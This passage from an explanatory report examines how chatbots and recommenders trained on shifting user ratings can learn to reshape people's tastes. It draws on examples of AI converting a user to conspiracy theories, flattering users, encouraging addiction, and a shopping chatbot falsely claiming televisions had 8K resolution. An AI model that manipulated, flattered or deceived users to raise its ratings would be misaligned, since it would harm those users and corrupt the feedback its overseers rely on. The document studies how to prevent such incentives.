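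In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and not showing them turns him back. Bob's ratings depend on his state:

| | Bob before exposure | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| System shows no conspiracy theories | 10 | −100 |
| System shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

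Over five steps, starting with Bob before exposure, the three most obvious objectives give these totals:

| Whose judgment counts | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: Bob at the start judges every step | 50 | −500 |
| Current: Bob judges each step as it happens | 50 | 300 |
| Final: Bob at the end judges every step | 50 | 500 |

Training on current or final judgments rewards the system for converting Bob. Under current judgments, converting him loses the system 100 points at the first step and gains it 100 at each of the next four. Under final judgments, there is no penalty, because his original objection isn't counted.

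Initial judgments protect Bob here only because the developer collected them before he became a conspiracy theorist. If he already was one when he gave them, the policy that scores highest on those judgments keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and converts him again if he loses interest. Retraining periodically may not help, since the converted Bob would repeat his request.

Training on people's initial judgments can also lead them into lives they dislike. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even at the expense of his happiness. An assistant trained on that ambition persuades him to become one. He then hates the life and rates every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

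Existing systems fit these categories only roughly. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time come closest to using current judgments. Carroll and colleagues place standard RLHF for chatbots closest to final judgments, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. So even a frozen reward model doesn't record purely initial judgments. Freezing it keeps out the effects of months of use, but not any effect an answer had on its own rater.

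Five other objectives try to limit the system's influence:

| Objective | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Myopic: maximise only the person's reaction to the next action | Favours clickbait, which pleases at once and destroys trust later |
| Natural shifts: use the judgments the person would have had by then without the system | Still favours clickbait, and still pushes the reluctant poet into poetry |
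| Constrained: maximise current judgments, but only with policies that leave the person's tastes to develop as they would have anyway | In most of the examples, permits only doing nothing |
| Privileged: choose one cognitive state as the right judge | The developer has to know which one is right |
| Unambiguously desirable: use only policies that every cognitive state rates at least as highly as having no system | In Bob's case, permits only doing nothing |

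The last objective allows some influence. In another example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every version of Taylor prefers either career to staying stuck, so an assistant may encourage one. But for most changes that a tutor or therapy chatbot could bring about, some version of the person would object. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk rewarding undesirable influence or are too cautious. Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose themselves, so the examples prove that each failure is possible but don't show how common it is.

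Adding up current ratings also misleads when people's use of the rating scale changes. Suppose a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, the same person rates everything 20 points higher, at 25 and 20, but still prefers being left alone by 5 points. Over four steps, leaving the person alone scores 20, while influencing them three times and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65. A chatbot trained this way could gain by making its users rate more generously. Pairwise comparisons would remove that incentive because a general rise in scores doesn't change them, just as a general loss of interest doesn't, as explained at the start.

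### One round at a time or many

Converting Bob gives a higher total reward than leaving him alone once the objective covers at least three steps. Over one step, showing him conspiracy theories gives −100 and leaving him alone gives 10. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, and over three they are 100 and 30.

Ordinary re-collection works one round at a time, and each new policy maximises the latest reward model's score without regard to what people will like afterwards. The earlier examples of escalation and lock-in all worked this way, so the changes in taste were a side effect. A system optimised across many rounds could choose outputs because of their effect on taste. Carroll and colleagues consider people with two possible cognitive states, where the change from one to the other is permanent. They prove that if the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without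 it, a system optimised over a long enough horizon will cause the change.

Optimizing over a longer horizon can also prevent harm. Clickbait increases reward over one step but not over many, because disappointed users stop trusting the recommendations. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason, and that the attempt succeeded. They add that a longer horizon could also give a recommender an incentive to encourage addiction, since the reward for doing so arrives too late to count over a short horizon. They consider it an open question whether real recommenders have learned such strategies.

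A developer can move from one kind of optimisation to the other without meaning to. Suppose the system still chooses one action at a time, but picks the action with the highest predicted total of Bob's current ratings over the next five steps. The first policy shows conspiracy theories only in rare random trials. The developer fits the predictions to the results, deploys a policy that acts on the new predictions, and repeats.

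| Predicted five-step total | Unexposed Bob, show nothing | Unexposed Bob, show | Converted Bob, show nothing | Converted Bob, show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From data on the first policy | 50 | −170 | −60 | 30 |
| From data on the second policy | 50 | 300 | −60 | 500 |

The second policy, based on the first set of predictions, leaves unexposed people alone and gives converted people more of what they like. Anyone converted by a random trial therefore keeps receiving conspiracy theories and rating them 100. These ratings make conversion look worthwhile, so the third policy converts everyone.

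Carroll and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining reaches the same policy as optimising over the whole period, if the predictions become accurate enough. They caution that accurate predictions are hard to obtain and that real audiences also change for other reasons. A chatbot's equivalent of the five-step total could be a reward such as "the user is still active next month". Refreshing a reward model for immediate ratings would not create this incentive, but refreshing a predictor of monthly activity might, even though developers would describe both systems as choosing one answer at a time.

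### The case for later reactions and the case for earlier ones

Unlike newcomers, people who have used a chatbot for a month have seen how often it is wrong, whether it praises everyone, and whether its advice worked. Similarly, Google users who learned from useless ads to click less became better judges of the ads. Long-term users are also the people who will use the next version. Training on their first impressions instead of their current reactions would treat everything they have learned as a distortion.

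The argument for training on earlier reactions is that a system should not be judged by preferences it created, since almost any policy could earn high ratings if it had enough time to change the person giving them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing people's worries satisfies them more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes Alice's worries, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. Her approval is sincere, but the assistant produced it, so it is poor evidence that the assistant served her well.

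Most people who try a new chatbot have used others, and even their first reactions reflect what they learned to expect from those. But this system did not cause those expectations, so its own training cannot push them further.

Two invented cases show where each argument holds. In one, a chatbot that answers questions about medicines always adds the sound advice to ask a pharmacist about drug interactions. In the other, it opens every answer by praising the question. In both cases, users rate answers with the habit at 80 at first and 60 a month later, and would rate answers without it at 70 both times. Training on the earlier ratings keeps both habits, while training on the later ones removes both. A sensible developer would probably keep the advice and drop the praise.

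The ratings are identical, so no rule based only on ratings and their dates can make that distinction. Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by using Bob's numbers in a different story. Diana is tired on her sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she has more energy and is glad to have been nudged. Many people would side with the later Diana and the earlier Bob, although the two cases are mathematically the same.

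When ratings alone don't show which reaction to train on, the reason they changed can help. A developer could tell newcomers something that long-term users have learned, for example that the chatbot praises nearly every question, and then ask them to rate the answer. If their rating of the praise drops from 80 to about 60, the long-term users have probably seen through a trick, and their later judgment deserves more weight. Telling newcomers that the chatbot often mentions pharmacists should barely change their rating of the reminder, because they still need the information. Long-term users' lower rating would then reflect boredom or the fact that they already know the risk.

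The later ratings still contain useful information about the reminder. Someone who has read it 30 times about the same two medicines gains little from reading it again. The developer could shorten it for that person and give it in full when a new medicine comes up. Current reactions are a good guide to how often to give the reminder and how long to make it, but not to whether it is true.

This check has limits. A description can bias newcomers, since telling them that a chatbot praises everyone invites disapproval. Some experience is also hard to pass on in words. Telling Diana that exercise will give her energy may not change her mind, but the view she forms after exercising could still be the better one.

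People may also keep liking flattery. At the end of the three-week trial of sycophantic advice, participants still rated the flattering chatbot above the neutral one. In that case, training on either earlier or later reactions would reward flattery, so choosing between them would not help.

### Ratings given after the consequences are known

A rater may judge advice better after learning what came of it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this mainly with a shopping chatbot. A customer who needs, say, an 8K television has three televisions to choose from. The chatbot can see each one's features, but the customer has to ask about them. In ordinary RLHF, the rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends, which rewards the chatbot for raising false hopes. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater judges the conversation only after a second model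 has simulated the customer's purchase and shown whether it met the need.

The simulation removes the incentive to deceive, even if it is inaccurate, as long as its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot then can't improve the predicted outcome by exaggerating. In the experiments, ordinary training raised satisfaction with the shopping chatbot while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One model trained this way produced the false claim that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The model trained with hindsight gave the correct answer.

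Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

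The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings. The second rating came soon after the first, so the 1.09-point drop almost certainly reflects new information rather than a change of taste. This is good evidence that a later judgment can be better than an earlier one.

The evidence for the training method is narrower. A large language model, not people, supplied the training ratings, and every participant had a definite requirement that a product either met or failed. The theory also assumes that the customer's preferences stay fixed while the outcome unfolds. Hindsight corrects false beliefs, but it would not correct a taste that the system had created, because a customer who had been converted, like Bob, would approve of the change.

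In the two test cases, hindsight would protect the pharmacist's reminder if the rater saw that it had prevented a dangerous combination. It would also expose flattery that led to a bad decision, but not a compliment that merely pleases, because that has no consequence for the rater to see. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower is better, Liang and colleagues' shopping models scored 0.685 before the extra training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667, a small improvement, after training on hindsight ratings.

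Simulating boredom would be harder than simulating a purchase, because the simulator would have to predict how someone feels about a phrase after a month, which is what re-collection is supposed to measure. Raters could instead read 20 answers from the same chatbot before judging the next one. That would reveal irritating repetition within an hour, although people may react differently when the same 20 answers are spread over weeks.

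### Return visits and other long-term outcomes

A developer could also wait to see whether people come back, and use that as the reward. This avoids asking for opinions, and it counts the people who leave, whom ratings miss. But it assumes that people return to what is good for them. In the month-long trial, some participants came to like their chatbot less while wanting it more, and a reward for return visits would count them as successes.

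Return visits are also hard to trace to particular answers. A user who leaves after 200 answers may have left because of one bad answer, a tiresome manner or the end of a project. If the pharmacist's reminder only slightly affects whether people return, the developer would need very many users to measure the effect, and until then training would not reward the reminder. Flattery could raise the return rate for months if users grew attached, or lower it if they saw through the flattery, but the rate would show only the net effect.

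Signals that come sooner also have problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists reactions that developers might use, such as closing the tab, asking for a different answer or writing an angry message. He warns that more specific rewards may make training unstable because reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit them.

Long-term outcomes are safer as a check on a finished version than as a reward. A company could train on ratings, keep a random group of users on the old version for several months, and cancel the update if noticeably more people left the new one. This would only weakly favor policies that create attachment, because the outcome would influence one decision by the company instead of every training step. The effect would grow if the company made many such decisions and always kept the version with the most return visits.

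### Raters who have not used the system

Instead of freezing the reward model or refreshing it with users' ratings, a developer can use ratings from a panel of people who have never used the chatbot. The developer recruits new members for every round, and they rate the latest outputs together with a fixed set of stored ones. Their ratings reflect changes in the wider world that a frozen reward model would miss, such as a new fashion in writing. They also largely exclude tastes that the system itself has created, which would influence ratings from users. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the panel approximates the natural-shifts objective.

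The approximation gets worse as a chatbot becomes popular, because even people who have never opened it may read emails and articles it helped write. Panel members also become familiar with the chatbot's outputs by rating them, so the developer has to replace members often, and each replacement adds noise.

A more basic weakness is that permanent newcomers keep making newcomers' mistakes. They would rightly keep approving the pharmacist's reminder, but they would also keep enjoying the praise, because none of them stays long enough to notice that everyone gets it. In the examples of Carroll and colleagues, a system following the natural-shifts objective leaves Bob alone but, for the same reason, still chooses clickbait.

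The panel is therefore more useful for comparison than for training. Suppose that over five rounds of re-collection, users' ratings of the latest version rise from 70 to 74 while the panel's fall from 70 to 58. The system has probably moved its users' tastes away from everyone else's, and the developer should find out how. If both ratings rise, most of the improvement does not depend on adaptation. The comparison works only while the panel's ratings stay out of the training data. Once the developer trains the policy on them, high panel ratings could be another case of over-optimisation.

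### Reward models that adapt to each person

Most reward models score a response the same way for everyone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proposes one that uses a few of a person's recent comparisons to adjust its predictions without retraining. Such a model could serve both people who have grown to like a style and those who have tired of it.

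Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this model, when trained only on which answer people chose, makes an error that more comparisons would not remove. An example with one feature, length, shows why. Under the formula described at the start, a person who values the longer answer 1 point more will choose it 73 per cent of the time, and a person who values it 3 points more will choose it 95 per cent of the time. The simplified model averages each person's choices, counting the longer answer as +1 and the shorter as −1, which gives 0.46 for the first person and 0.91 for the second. It then multiplies the average by a constant. If the constant is right for the first person, the model puts the second person's preference at 1.96 points instead of 3 and predicts that they will choose the longer answer 88 per cent of the time instead of 95.

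The proof by Sun and colleagues covers only a single-layer model that reads its examples in this linear way, though they present the result as a fundamental limit of binary choices. A model that applied the formula in reverse could recover the 3 points from the 95 per cent. The result is better read as a warning about one design than as proof that choices contain too little information.

Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. The reported improvements on simulated and human data are large. Exposure could distort this signal, because someone who has compared hundreds of answers may decide quickly from practice, and the model would then overestimate how strong their preference is.

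Rapid adaptation also depends on noticing that a person has changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 leading language models on simulated users with six months of conversation each. One user likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct advice but never says so. The models were given five possible answers, one of which suited her old preference, and had to choose the one that suited her now. Every model chose the outdated answer in more than a quarter of its mistakes, which is the share expected if mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong answers. The best model answered 52.8 per cent of questions correctly, and ten did worse than random guessing.

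The test is harder than ordinary use, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history. An event such as a promotion also doesn't determine what someone will want next, so some mistakes may be due to missing evidence. Still, a system can have a person's whole recent history and behave as if its reward model were frozen. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points in two of the newest models. Occasionally asking users whether they still want what they once asked for may therefore help more than improving the system's memory.

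The changes in this test came from life events, not from using the chatbot. To make the changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate preferences that a planned event might affect. After 17.5 per cent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by three points or more on a seven-point scale. A reward model that ignored such changes would serve people badly even if nobody adapted to a chatbot.

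The choice between earlier and later reactions matters more with an adaptive reward model, because it always favors the most recent ones. It would stop rewarding the praise soon after a user saw through it, and the pharmacist's reminder soon after the user grew bored. It would also start rewarding agreement with Bob's conspiracy theories within a few comparisons, without the delay of ordinary retraining. A developer could limit this by letting the model adapt on tone and length but not on accuracy or safety.

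### Varied outputs and written standards

Varying the outputs avoids part of the problem because people see less of any one thing and have less chance to get used to it. This works only if repetition causes the change in their reactions. Meta's removal of stock phrases and YouTube's more varied home page suggest that variety is worth having, and in the earlier arithmetic on fatigue and recovery it was the better choice when people tire faster than a developer can retrain. Mixing fixed reference data into training can also keep less common styles available.

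Variety works well for the pharmacist's reminder, since the chatbot can make the same point in different words, but it may do harm with flattery. People discover that praise is empty partly by hearing the same compliment repeatedly. If a chatbot had 50 different compliments, users would take longer to notice that its praise was empty, and its ratings would stay high for longer. The developer therefore has to know that a response is good before using variety to keep people from getting bored with it.

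Written standards can supply that judgment. The developer writes down what a good answer must do, such as mention a dangerous interaction or praise work only for qualities it has, and trains judges to apply the text whether or not they enjoy the answer. These standards would keep the reminder and remove the praise in both the first month and the tenth. They suit accuracy much better than tone, as Coyne's distinction implies.

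Experience with written standards is mixed so far. A standard that included a test for sycophancy might have stopped OpenAI from releasing the GPT-4o update. Meta reduced emojis by changing its annotators' guidelines, but it made the change only after a version had failed. Its guidelines were otherwise steady, yet its reward models still became less accurate on later batches, so judges still have to label new outputs.

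Judges may also drift, growing more tolerant of common faults as they see thousands of answers. A developer can check for this by mixing old answers with known verdicts in among the new ones. The standard the judges apply is harder to check. Carroll and colleagues would class it as a privileged judge. A company that profits from the chatbot may write a standard that leaves out the faults that keep people coming back.
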